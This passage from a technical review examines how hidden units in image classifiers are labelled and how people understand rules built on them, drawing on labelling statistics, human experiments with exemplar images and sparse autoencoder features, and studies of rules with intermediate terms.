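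They also tried two other ways of choosing labels. One, CLIP-Dissect, uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to choose from 20,000 common English words. For the other, they gave the language model GPT-4 the object tags from active and inactive images and asked what distinguished the two groups.

| Method | Neurons with an accepted label | Different labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 20 | 19 |
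| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 |

GPT-4 produced the most accepted labels, but many of them name a whole scene, such as "Bedroom", "Kitchen" or "Street Scene". These labels fit easily because they are close to the classes the network has to tell apart, and for the same reason they would be nearly useless in a rule.

### How much an active neuron tells the reader

The 80% standard does not account for how often *other* pictures activate the neuron. The neuron labelled "building" activates for 89% of building pictures, but also for 72% of pictures from the other searches. One table in the paper gives these figures for activation above 80% of the maximum, but another gives them for any activation above zero, which fits the rest of the data better. Some of the other pictures, such as those of skyscrapers, also contain buildings. Even so, "building" was the only one of the 20 accepted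 Concept Induction labels for which the statistical test showed no significant difference between pictures from the label's own search and pictures from the other searches.

"Cross_walk" is a better label, because only 29% of other pictures activate its neuron. The chance that a picture that activates the neuron shows a crosswalk also depends on how common crosswalks are. The table applies the measured rates to 1,000 hypothetical photographs, 100 of which show a crosswalk.

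| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 photographs with a crosswalk | 89 | 11 |
| 900 photographs without one | 260 | 640 |

Neuron 1 is active on 349 photographs, but only 89 of them show a crosswalk. A reader who takes "neuron 1 is active" to mean "there is a crosswalk" would be wrong about three times out of four.

Dalal and colleagues sensibly want to give an error margin with each label, but they misinterpret the figure they use. For the label "buffet", 12.4% of pictures from other searches activate the neuron above 20% of its maximum. They conclude that when the neuron is this active, detecting a buffet is "wrong in at most about 12.374% of cases". That conclusion requires the share of activating pictures that lack a buffet, but 12.4% is the share of pictures without a buffet that activate the neuron. If 5% of photographs show a buffet, at least 74% of these detections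 would be wrong. On a second collection of photographs, where people had checked which objects were present, the 12.4% figure rose to 25.8%, although the figures for most other labels fell.

Internet searches also return pictures that include an object's usual surroundings. Neuron 3 passes the test for night tables, pillows, dressers and bedrooms, since at least 90% of the pictures for each label activate it. Most pictures of night tables probably also show a bed, so the test can't establish which of these the neuron responds to. A stricter test would use pictures of night tables in a shop and beds without night tables.

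### Exemplars and the threshold

Researchers choose a kernel's label from the images that activate it most strongly, but its literal is true for every image on which its activation reaches the threshold. NeSyFOLD's training set for three classes has 12,000 images. If a kernel is active on a quarter of them, a label chosen from ten images has to describe what the kernel responds to in 3,000.

Dalal and colleagues' measurements show how much the threshold can matter. Neuron 43 is labelled "central reservation", the strip that divides a highway. The table gives the share of pictures from other searches that activate the neuron at each threshold.

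| Activation required | Other pictures that reach it |
|---|---|
| Above 60% of the maximum | 2.9% |
| Above 40% | 19.7% |
| Above 20% | 58.0% |
| Above zero | 85.0% |

Few other pictures activate the neuron at the highest level, but nearly all of them do at the lowest, so the same label would be very misleading in a rule with a low threshold. Raising the threshold would help, but it would also make the condition false for more pictures that do show a central reservation. The published figures give the share of matching pictures only for activation above zero, so they can't be used to work out how many more.

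Concept Induction has a related weakness, since it chooses a label without considering images whose activation is between 20% and 80% of the maximum. The threshold of an ERIC or NeSyFOLD rule could easily lie in that range. To find out whether a label fits the literal, and not just the images that activate the kernel most strongly, researchers would have to test it on images just above and just below the rule's threshold. Separate experiments with readers are needed to find out whether exemplars teach people where that threshold lies.

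### Labels after "not"

Negated literals are common, making up 25 of the 46 conditions on kernels in the ordinary NeSyFOLD list for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens. They have no exemplar images of their own. The ten images with the lowest norms would be a poor substitute, because they may have nothing in common except that the kernel barely responds to them.

Readers therefore have to infer "not bed" from the label "bed", which is reliable only if nearly every bed activates the kernel. The adherence test doesn't measure this, but the crosswalk figures can be used to check it. In the invented set of 1,000 photographs, the neuron is inactive on 651, and 640 of these, or 98%, have no crosswalk. The label is therefore far more reliable after "not" than on its own.

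Much of this is because 90% of the photographs have no crosswalk. If half of them had one, a crosswalk would be present about 75% of the time when the neuron was active, and absent about 86% of the time when it was inactive. So the same label can be reliable in one rule and misleading in another, depending on whether the rule negates it and how common the object is in the images.

As a future application, Padalkar and colleagues suggest using already labelled kernels to write a rule by hand, such as "sand and water, therefore beach", for a class the network has never seen. This would also be a demanding test of the labels. If a kernel labelled "sand" actually responded to desert roads in general, the new rule would probably fail on beaches.

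### Kernels that respond to several things

A polysemantic kernel has no single correct label. NeSyFOLD therefore allows several concepts in one label, such as "sink1_toilet1_wall5". Readers can't tell from the label whether the kernel responds to a corner of the bathroom that contains all three, or to sinks in some photographs and toilets in others.

The labelling procedure adds up the scores from all ten photographs, which hides how the concepts are distributed among them. Suppose one kernel's active region is half sink and half toilet in every photograph, while another's is all sink in five photographs and all toilet in the other five. Each concept gets half of the total score for both kernels, so they receive the same label even though only the second is polysemantic. The researchers could separate these cases by publishing the scores for each photograph.

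A narrow margin can also leave a kernel's second meaning out of its label. If a kernel responds to beds in six of the ten photographs and windows in four, the scores could be 0.6 and 0.4. With a margin of 0.05, the kernel would get only the label "bed", and a reader couldn't tell that it also responds to windows.

A polysemantic unit can be hard to recognise. In Dalal and colleagues' experiment, for example, the three methods gave neuron 18 three different labels, and each label passed both the 80% standard and the statistical test.

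| Method | Label for neuron 18 | Matching pictures that activate it | Other pictures that activate it | Average activation on held-out matching pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | Slope | 92% | 70% | 1.59 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Dining | 93% | 74% | 3.01 |
| GPT-4 | Outdoor scenery | 92% | 74% | 2.30 |

Slopes and outdoor scenery are related, but dining is unrelated to both. The neuron may be polysemantic, or it may simply respond a little to almost everything, since at least 70% of other pictures also activate it. Dining pictures activate it nearly twice as strongly as pictures of slopes do, so "slope" is probably not the best single label. Either way, a reader who saw only one of these labels could be confident in it and badly misinformed.

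Dalal and colleagues expect a network to spread information over groups of neurons, so they are not surprised that individual neurons respond to many things. Their results for skyscrapers support this expectation. Neuron 22 is active on 99% of skyscraper pictures but also on 55% of others. Neurons 22, 26, 54 and 63 are all active together on 81% of skyscraper pictures and on 13% of others.

This is encouraging for rules, which also combine conditions. A rule that requires all four neurons could be a fairly good detector of skyscrapers even though none of its literals is. The result also suggests that labelling each literal separately may be the wrong approach. A single label for the whole combination would be shorter and more accurate than "skyscraper and skyscraper and skyscraper and skyscraper", which looks like a mistake.

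### Conditions with a built-in meaning

Another approach is to design the network so that the conditions in its rules don't need labels. A ProtoPNet, or prototypical part network, learns prototypes, small patches representative of the training images, and classifies a new image by how closely parts of it resemble them. *Global Interpretability for ProtoPNet Using Rule-Based Explanations* (Parise and Mac Namee, 2025) turns these resemblances into conditions and learns rules from them. One rule identifies a black-billed cuckoo if the image contains prototypes 78 and 77 and does not contain prototype 22. The reader sees the three patches beside the rule.

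In a test on ten kinds of birds, the method produced 71 rules with an average of 2.42 conditions each, or about 172 conditions in total. The rules are 71.6% accurate, compared with 85.1% for the network, and their fidelity to the network is 70.4%. The test set had only about 84 images, so the rules' accuracy and fidelity could each easily be off by ten percentage points. Studies with users are planned, but none have been reported yet.

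The patches are a clear improvement on a code, especially for negated conditions, because the reader can at least see what has to be absent. But a patch doesn't show in what respect another image has to resemble it. Parise and Mac Namee interpret the cuckoo prototypes as plumage patterns, but the network compares patches by their hidden features, so the resemblance could lie in the colour or the background. Like ten exemplars, a single patch also doesn't show how weak a resemblance can be and still count. As they describe it, their method adds random noise to the score before applying the threshold, so a borderline patch could count as present one time and absent another.

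In *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues use rules whose conditions can already include a word, the name of a class. They first train a small network to guess an image's class from one seven-by-seven-pixel patch (eight by eight for faces) and its position. A second, larger network receives the whole image together with these guesses. The rules describe the second network, and each condition concerns either a pixel or the probability of a class at a certain position. For example, a rule for the digit 0 requires one patch to have at least a 67.65% probability of belonging to a 0.

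Some of these rules are easy to follow. One rule for the digit 9 requires three patches around the loop to look like parts of a 9. Boutay and colleagues point out that an 8 could satisfy all three conditions, so the rule also requires a patch near the bottom to have a low probability of belonging to an 8.

They tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and faces that are either happy or not (FER2013), with a single run on each.

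| Images | Rules | Conditions per rule | Accuracy of the rules | Accuracy of the network | Reported fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,825 | 3.18 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Colour photographs | 22,233 | 3.98 | 72.8% | 92.7% | 76.6% |
| Faces | 7,277 | 3.75 | 86.2% | 92.5% | 91.5% |

The individual rules are short, but the 22,233 rules for colour photographs contain about 88,000 conditions, and each rule covers only about six training images on average. The reported fidelity also overstates how well the rules match the network, because Boutay and colleagues count the rules as agreeing with the network when no rule applies to an image. This happens for 24% of the colour photographs in the test set. Without those images, fidelity would be about 69%.

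The conditions are precisely defined, but the class names in them can still mislead. The small network correctly classifies only 33% of patches from the colour photographs, so a high probability of "frog" is weak evidence of a frog. One rule for trucks includes a condition on the probability of "frog" at the front of the truck, and Boutay and colleagues suggest that the brown, grey and blue colours there may be responsible. To interpret the condition, they had to look at the picture and guess what the network was responding to, much as Townsend and colleagues did with kernel 88.

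## Experiments on what example images teach people about a hidden unit

Readers who get exemplar images instead of a word have to work out what a kernel responds to. Several groups have tested how well people do this by showing them images that strongly activate one unit of a network, then asking them to predict its response to new images. The unit is usually a kernel, and the researchers average its feature map to get a single number for each image. These experiments test whether people can learn what a single literal means, although they don't involve rules.

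### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) believe *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* reports the first such test of a network's intermediate layers. In the main version, one side of the screen showed nine images that activate a kernel most strongly, and the other side showed nine that activate it least. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the kernel's range. Participants had to choose which activates the kernel more, so guessing would be right half the time.

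Ten people familiar with convolutional networks did this for 45 kernels of Inception V1, an older image classifier also called GoogLeNet. The experiment compared three kinds of help:

- **Natural exemplars**, which are photographs. Participants were right 92% of the time.
- **Synthetic images**, which a program makes by starting from random noise and changing the pixels until the kernel responds very strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time.
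- **No reference images.** Participants were close to chance.

Participants were more accurate, more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. This surprised the researchers, who had included photographs only as a baseline. A synthetic image for a feather detector is supposed to isolate the feathers, whereas a photograph that activates the detector probably also shows a beak and some sky. The result supports the choice of photographs as exemplars in the work on rules.

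A second experiment used 80 kernels and 23 people. Ten of them were experts, who did no better than the others. Accuracy depended a good deal on how many images people saw. With a single strongly activating image, they were right 73% of the time if it was a photograph and about 64% if it was synthetic. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they were right 91% of the time for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. ERIC's labellers had ten strongly activating images for each kernel but no weakly activating ones.

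The researchers also checked whether hand-picked kernels give too favourable an impression. Nine of the 45 kernels in the first experiment were chosen for being especially interpretable, and people found these only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones.

### Differences between layers and networks

Borowski and colleagues found high accuracy in most layers of Inception V1. Participants could match the stripes and textures typical of lower layers as well as the objects typical of higher ones. Pictures may therefore help more in the lower layers than the difficulty of naming those kernels suggests. Only the lowest and highest of the nine layers seemed slightly harder, though with ten responses per kernel this may be noise. For one kernel in the highest layer, only four of the ten participants were right with photographs, but nine were right with synthetic images.

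Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with 767 units from nine networks. At least 63 online workers completed it for each network, and 30 people judged each unit. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

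With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, though they did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. Photographs again helped more than synthetic images for every network tested with both. A layer's position didn't predict how easy its units were to learn, except in two networks trained on the 400 million images, where later layers were easier. So anyone building rules from the last convolutional layer can't assume its kernels are easier to learn from pictures than those in earlier layers.

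Individual units differed much more than networks did, but the researchers couldn't find out why. They expected units that are active on few images to be easier to understand, because such units might respond to something more specific, but they found no meaningful relation. This is a reason to be cautious about the claim that sparse training makes rules easier to understand, although these networks weren't trained that way and the result might not apply to networks that were.

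### What the weakest images contribute

Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' study said the weakly activating images were a crucial clue. If one of the new photographs clearly belonged with those images, participants could infer that the other was the answer, even if they had no idea what the kernel responded to.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how well people do by elimination alone. They kept the weak images but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the exact middle of each unit's range, which reveal little about what the unit responds to. Accuracy should then have been 50%, but it was 60.0% for the convolutional network ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 participants).

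In the 2023 experiment, the scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. The order reverses when each score is measured from its own baseline: ResNet-50's score is 23 points higher and ViT-B/32's is about 26 points higher. Both baselines are above 50%, so 50% is too low a baseline for judging how much the strong exemplars teach people.

The weak images can also mislead people about what "not active" means in a rule. Borowski and colleagues measured activation before the step that replaces negative values with zero, so their weakest images produced strongly negative values. Suppose a kernel's strongest images show dogs and its weakest show people. A participant who notices this can answer every trial correctly. But rules usually use values from after that step, where "not active" can be equally true of people, cars and lamps, and the participant has learned nothing about cars or lamps.

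### Photographs nearer the threshold

All these results come from photographs that produce extreme activations. In Borowski and colleagues' main task, the strongly activating photograph was among the 110 that activated the unit most, out of 50,000, but a literal can be true of a large share of all images.

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their experiment on ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on 400 million images, this time using less extreme new photographs. They took these from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of each unit's activations, with matching ones from the low end, and left the reference images unchanged. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, where it was close to chance with synthetic reference images, and fell further at the 95th and 85th. A unit that was easy in the original task was not necessarily easy in the harder ones.

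The researchers considered whether the harder task was unfair, since a unit might respond to one thing at its maximum and to something else at moderate levels. They argue against this because the activations form a single smooth peak. But two kinds of image can also produce a single peak if their activations overlap, so the objection may be right for some units. Even then, someone reading the rules would need to know about both kinds of image.

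Even the 85th percentile is probably well above the threshold of many literals, including ERIC's, which use the kernel's mean.

A rule also requires a different kind of judgment. Participants compared two photographs, but someone applying a rule has one photograph and must decide whether the kernel's response to it passes the threshold. Psychologists have a standard model for estimating how much harder this is. It assumes that each photograph gives a person a noisy impression of the unit's response. If *d* is the gap between the average impressions of strong and weak photographs, measured in standard deviations of the noise, then:

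- accuracy with two photographs = Φ(*d* ÷ √2)
- accuracy with one photograph = Φ(*d* ÷ 2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the second formula assumes that the person uses the best cut-off. The table applies the model to the two main results. Its last two columns show how often someone would judge every literal in a rule correctly if the rule had two or four literals and the mistakes were independent.

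| Accuracy with two photographs | Accuracy with one | Two literals, both right | Four literals, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 80% | 72% | 52% | 27% |

These are estimates, and a mistake about one literal doesn't always change the rule's answer. However, they are optimistic because they are based on extreme photographs and assume that people know where the threshold lies, which exemplars don't show. None of the experiments asked people to judge a threshold or combine several units, so we can't determine the accuracy of a whole rule from their results.

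### Which part of the photograph matters

People may know which photographs activate a kernel without knowing what in them activates it, as with the neuron that might be responding to night tables or to beds.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with photographs that strongly activate a unit of Inception V1. They made two copies of each photograph and covered a different place in each copy with a plain square. One square reduced the unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate the unit and had to choose which copy activated it more. The experiment used 18 units and five conditions, with 50 online workers in each condition.

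| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Photographs, synthetic images, or a mixture | 66–68% |
| Photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch | 66–67% |

People chose correctly 60% of the time without references, probably because they assumed that the more striking part of the photograph mattered more. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object most visible would give 63% accuracy. References improved accuracy by only 6 to 8 points, and those that pointed directly to the important patch helped no more than ordinary photographs. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online workers, so a lack of effort or expertise doesn't explain the result.

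The squares were all the same size, so they may have covered too much or too little of what the unit responds to. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects. Still, the result casts doubt on labels chosen by eye, such as "crowd" for a kernel that might respond to shopfronts.

### Matching by appearance

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Because of this expense, researchers have looked for a program that can replace the participants.

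*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes an early attempt to use LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look, to choose between the same pairs of photographs. LPIPS scores agree with people's on the early layers of ResNet-50. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) present another measure based on similarity, which correlates well with the human results. They applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate networks tend to have units that are harder to interpret. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports computed measures of how clearly exemplars share a theme, which often did better than the participants in its user studies.

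These programs make large comparisons possible, but their success also reveals a weakness of the task. A program can do well by picking the photograph that looks more like the strong references, without identifying what the unit represents. People may be doing the same. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and that "the reasons for this are unclear to us".

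An untrained network would be a useful comparison because, even without training, its kernels may respond similarly to images that look alike. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) includes one in a related experiment where people match groups of 24 images that activate the same channel.

High accuracy in the forced-choice task therefore shows that people can sort images by one unit's response, at least when the responses are extreme. This ability would help someone apply a rule, but not necessarily notice that the rule is absurd, because participants never have to say what the unit responds to.

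### Features from sparse autoencoders

More recent experiments do ask people what a unit responds to. Many of them replace kernels or neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature responds to only one thing, unlike a polysemantic kernel. Colin and colleagues used a dictionary of 7,680 features for most of the networks they studied, and 38 of these could be active for any one patch of an image. A rule could in principle use such features as its conditions.

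Colin and colleagues studied six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, with heatmaps showing where the feature is active. The researchers replaced the forced-choice task with two other tasks so that participants could not answer by elimination.

In the first experiment, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought the feature was active. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50, and a click on the strongest spot scores 100. Between these, the score rises linearly with the percentage of pixels that have lower activation than the clicked spot. For example, suppose the average lies at the 70th percentile of a photograph's pixels and someone clicks on a spot at the 91st. That is 21 of the 30 percentiles above the average, so the score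 is 50 + 50 × 21/30 = 85.

In the second task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A language model then measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were, with 1 meaning identical.

| Network | Pointing score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
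| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People could usually find the right area, and they did best with ViT-B. The last four networks, which are general-purpose models trained without class labels, all scored below ViT-B despite being about the same size.

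DINOv2 produced the highest confidence but the lowest pointing score and the least agreement, so people can feel that they understand a feature when they don't. This is a problem for researchers who choose labels by eye without testing them, and for studies that rely on ratings. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, 16 students judged whether features and neurons were interpretable by answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No".

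Features were easier to understand in networks where they tended to be active in a small area of the image. The correlation with the pointing score was 0.91, but only six networks were compared. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar relation among individual units and found none, so it is too early to recommend choosing kernels for rules this way.

The naming task comes closer than the forced choice to what a reader of rules needs, but people can agree on a description that is wrong. Colin and colleagues therefore also used CLIP to measure how well each description fits the image patches that activate the feature most. Typical scores were between 0.253 and 0.274, compared with 0.19 for mismatched descriptions and patches. The descriptions contain some information, but the scores don't measure how often a person would judge a description correct.

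The experiment also doesn't test whether people can tell if a feature is active at all. The researchers chose features that were among the three most important for the network's answer on the new photograph, so participants only had to find them. Because every feature came from a sparse autoencoder, the results can't show whether such features are easier to understand than ordinary kernels.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment closer to judging a literal. Its 21 initial participants named two features, each from five photographs that strongly activated it, and then rated the activation of 16 patches in each of ten new photographs as low, medium or high. Half of the new photographs were random, so participants had to recognise when a feature was absent or weak as well as when it was strong.

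The two features respond to leafless branches and bodies of water, which are easier to name than what a kernel like 269 responds to. The experiment still took people 25 minutes on average. At that pace, studying and being tested on the 33 kernels in ERIC's smallest set of road-scene rules would take almost seven hours.

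## Experiments on how people read rules with intermediate terms

Even a reader who knew exactly what every kernel responds to would have to combine those conditions to apply a rule. The closest tests of this skill use rules with intermediate terms, words or codes that stand for something defined elsewhere. A hidden literal is an intermediate term because it stands for the result of a calculation in the earlier layers.

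Such terms ought to help most when readers already know them. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but that one item can be a chunk of several things. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Someone who had never heard of those agencies would gain much less from the grouping. Similarly, dividing QEDDLC into QE, DD and LC helps people little if they don't know what those three kernels respond to.

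Doshi-Velez and Kim apply the idea to explanations in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), calling the basic units of an explanation cognitive chunks. One of their examples is "chair" for a collection of pixels, the kind of unit a kernel's label is supposed to provide. They also ask whether people can handle as many prototypes as simple features, since a prototype can contain far more information.

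### The same rules with and without an intermediate term

In 2016, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, tested people on small programs about family trees. One program defines the great-grandparent relation but calls it p, so that the name gives nothing away. In plain words, the version with an intermediate term, p1, is:

1. p holds between A and D if p1 holds between A and B, between B and C, and between C and D.
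2. p1 holds between two people if the first is the father of the second.
3. p1 holds between two people if the first is the mother of the second.

Without p1, the program needs eight rules, one for each sequence of fathers and mothers. The first requires A to be the father of B, B the father of C, and C the father of D. The second is the same except that C is the mother of D.

The counts in the table are for a reader who checks the conditions one at a time with the rules in view. "Places to keep" means the points in the rules that the reader must remember at once. For example, while looking up p1, the reader must remember which part of rule 1 to return to.

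| | Written out | With p1 | With p1, once the reader recognises it as "parent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules to consult | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Conditions to consult | 24 | 5 | 3 |
| Places to keep | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The intermediate term removes most of the reading but gives the reader one more thing to keep track of. Once the reader recognises the term, that extra effort disappears, and they can read the whole program as "a parent of a parent of a parent".

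Each further level of definitions adds another place in the rules that a reader has to remember. NeSyFOLD's sparse list for five kinds of room has a chain of five nested exceptions, so a reader could have to remember six places at once.

### Family relations in familiar words and in codes

Schmid and colleagues tested 78 cognitive science students who had all taken a course in the programming language Prolog. The students worked through programs for four relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Each student saw two of the programs with p1 and two without. Some students saw programs with the words "father" and "mother", while others saw the codes q1 and q2 instead, with two-letter strings in place of people's names.

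Each program came with seven questions, such as whether p holds between two particular people. The students also had to suggest a meaningful name for p, and for p1 if the program contained it. The program appeared again alongside the first question, so the test didn't depend on memory alone.

Familiar words led to higher average scores on all four programs, but the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather, where it was about 1.55 points out of 7. Even this result is doubtful, because the two versions of the grandfather program, as printed, define different relations. The written-out version requires A to be the father of B, and B to be a parent of C. The version with p1 requires A to be a parent of B, and B to be the father of C, so it includes a father's mother and leaves out a mother's father. If the students saw it as printed, "grandfather" was the wrong name for it.

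Codes did fairly little harm, which isn't surprising. The students had a family tree and a list of facts in front of them, so they could check whether q1 held between two people without knowing that it meant "father". They were in much the same position as the clerk with a list of active kernels.

The intermediate term, p1, didn't improve scores in general. It came closest to helping with the great-grandparent relation, where it saves the most reading. Among students who had codes and named the relation only after answering the questions, those given p1 scored about 1.6 points higher, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

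The students' scores were more closely related to whether they could name p. Each of the last three columns gives the number of students and their average score out of 7.

| Program | Conditions written out | Conditions with p1 | Correct name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 4 | 4 | 28 / 6.68 | 46 / 5.15 | 4 / 4.75 |
| Grandparent | 8 | 4 | 50 / 6.56 | 23 / 5.04 | 5 / 3.40 |
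| Great-grandparent | 24 | 5 | 54 / 6.76 | 18 / 5.78 | 6 / 3.00 |
| Ancestor | 6 | 5 | 32 / 5.75 | 39 / 3.08 | 7 / 2.86 |

Someone who guessed every answer would score about 3, since five of the questions had two answers to choose from and two had four. On the first three programs, students who gave a wrong name did much better than guessing. Many of their names were near misses, such as "grandson" or "grandfather" for grandparent, and an approximate idea of the relation was enough to answer most questions. For ancestor, the wrong names were typically too general, such as "related", and the students who gave them did no better than guessing. The ancestor program is also harder to follow because it defines p partly in terms of p.

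These results don't prove that having a name improves understanding. Students who understood a program may have been better at both naming it and answering questions about it. Asking them to name the relation first didn't generally raise their scores, though it should have if the name itself helped.

Schmid and colleagues had earlier tried the material on 16 computer science students at Imperial College London who had a stronger background in logic. Thirteen of them answered every question correctly, and most named the programs correctly even when they saw only codes. Some had written names next to the codes before answering, without being told to. People with enough training can therefore work out what a code means, at least when they have its definition.

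The published naming results are for p, the relation that the whole program defines. For hidden literals, it would be more useful to know how many students recognised p1 as "parent", because a kernel, like p1, is a term inside a rule.

Students who took longer tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.38). Schmid and colleagues suggest that if someone can't quickly name a term, the system could show examples of when it holds, such as by highlighting pairs of people in the family tree. Exemplar images do the same for kernels, but the student would also have the term's definition.

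### Rules that students couldn't find for themselves

In 2018, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested whether learned rules could meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which requires rules to make people better at a task than the examples alone would. They gave 43 students a problem with the same logical structure as the grandparent problem, but set it in an invented branch of chemistry, so the students couldn't rely on what they knew about families.

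One group of 22 students first tried to work out the rules from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 then scored an average of 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they saw the rules a learning program had found, their average rose to 5.24. A second group of 21 students saw the rules without first trying to find them and averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

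*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still describes this experiment as the first demonstration of Michie's criterion. The improvement is large, but the starting score of 1.76 is lower than the 3 points that guessing would give. Students could answer "don't know", and many probably did before they saw the rules, so part of the increase may come from a greater willingness to answer. The second group's score of 4.33 is better than guessing but well short of mastery.

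The experiment used four rules, the same number as the written-out version of grandparent, so they probably had no intermediate term. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can apply rules about relations they have never heard of, but it doesn't show that they can do so when the rules refer to further definitions.

Later work on the same criterion suggests that learned rules don't always help. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* discusses a conjecture that rules can harm people's understanding if learning them involves searching through more possibilities than working memory can handle. The number of possibilities depends on the number of terms as well as the length of the rules. For example, the 33 kernels in ERIC's smallest set of road-scene rules allow 5,456 combinations of three conditions, even without negations. Someone trying to learn how the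 classifier works might need to search through these, though someone who only reads a finished rule may not.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested explanations written by large language models. It concluded that these explanations "do not yet suffice" for teaching people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about.

### What takes readers the most time

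Lage and colleagues varied the rules more systematically. They wrote rule sets by hand and told participants that a machine learning system had used them to recommend meals or medicines to aliens. They chose aliens so that participants would have no prior knowledge of what the recipients like to eat. An on-screen dictionary listed the foods or medicines in each category.

They recruited 900 online workers, 150 for each of six experiments, but analysed the results of only 367. Most of the others had failed the practice questions, so the results apply to people who could already use such rules reasonably well. Each participant did three kinds of task: predicting a recommendation, checking whether a given recommendation was right, and working out whether a change in the alien's situation would make a difference.

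The intermediate terms were newly defined concepts. In an example from *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier study by the same group, an alien counts as "windy" if it is checking the news or coughing. Suppose that a windy, sleepy alien wants vegetables. The rules can express this in two ways:

- **With a named concept:** "checking the news or coughing → windy" on one line, and "windy and sleepy → vegetables" on another.
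- **Written out:** "(checking the news or coughing) and sleepy → vegetables" on a single line.

The table gives the estimated effect of each change on response time and on a rating of difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). The ranges cover both the meal and the medicine experiments. Lage and colleagues' text appears to swap the labels that their tables use for these two, but this doesn't affect the ranges.

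| Change to the rules | Extra seconds per question | Increase in rated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0–1.2 | 0.05 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.6–2.4 | 0.12 |
| One more new concept | 5.9–6.0 | 0.18–0.25 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9–13.0 | 0.12–0.23 |
| Repeating the conditions once more | 0.9–1.9 | 0.06–0.07 |

New concepts had the largest overall effect. Going from one to five new concepts added about 24 seconds to response time, while going from two to ten lines added only about nine. The effect of repeated conditions was too small to distinguish from chance. The effects of line length and the number of lines on response time were statistically significant in only one of the two settings.

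Participants were also slower when the concepts had names. This was surprising, since breaking complex reasoning into smaller parts might be expected to make it easier. Lage and colleagues suggest that participants may have been quicker with a single long line than with two lines they had to connect. Another likely reason is that each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, so naming it saved little reading. Naming saves more in the great-grandparent program, where p1 replaces 24 conditions with 5.

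Some of the six seconds for each new concept must be due to an extra step of reasoning rather than the concept's unfamiliarity. The researchers designed the questions so that participants had to use every concept to reach the answer, whereas they could often skip an extra line. A reader of rules over kernels has to make sense of each unfamiliar kernel and also reason with it, because a rule applies only when all its conditions are true.

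None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people took more time over harder rules instead of making more mistakes. In their pilot studies, accuracy was much lower when people had to answer quickly.

In all six experiments, people were least accurate when they had to work out whether a change would make a difference. Their odds of answering correctly were 31% to 82% lower than for simple predictions, and they took about 9 to 21 seconds longer. An engineer would want to ask this kind of question about a network, such as whether it would still classify a photograph as a street if there were no people in it.

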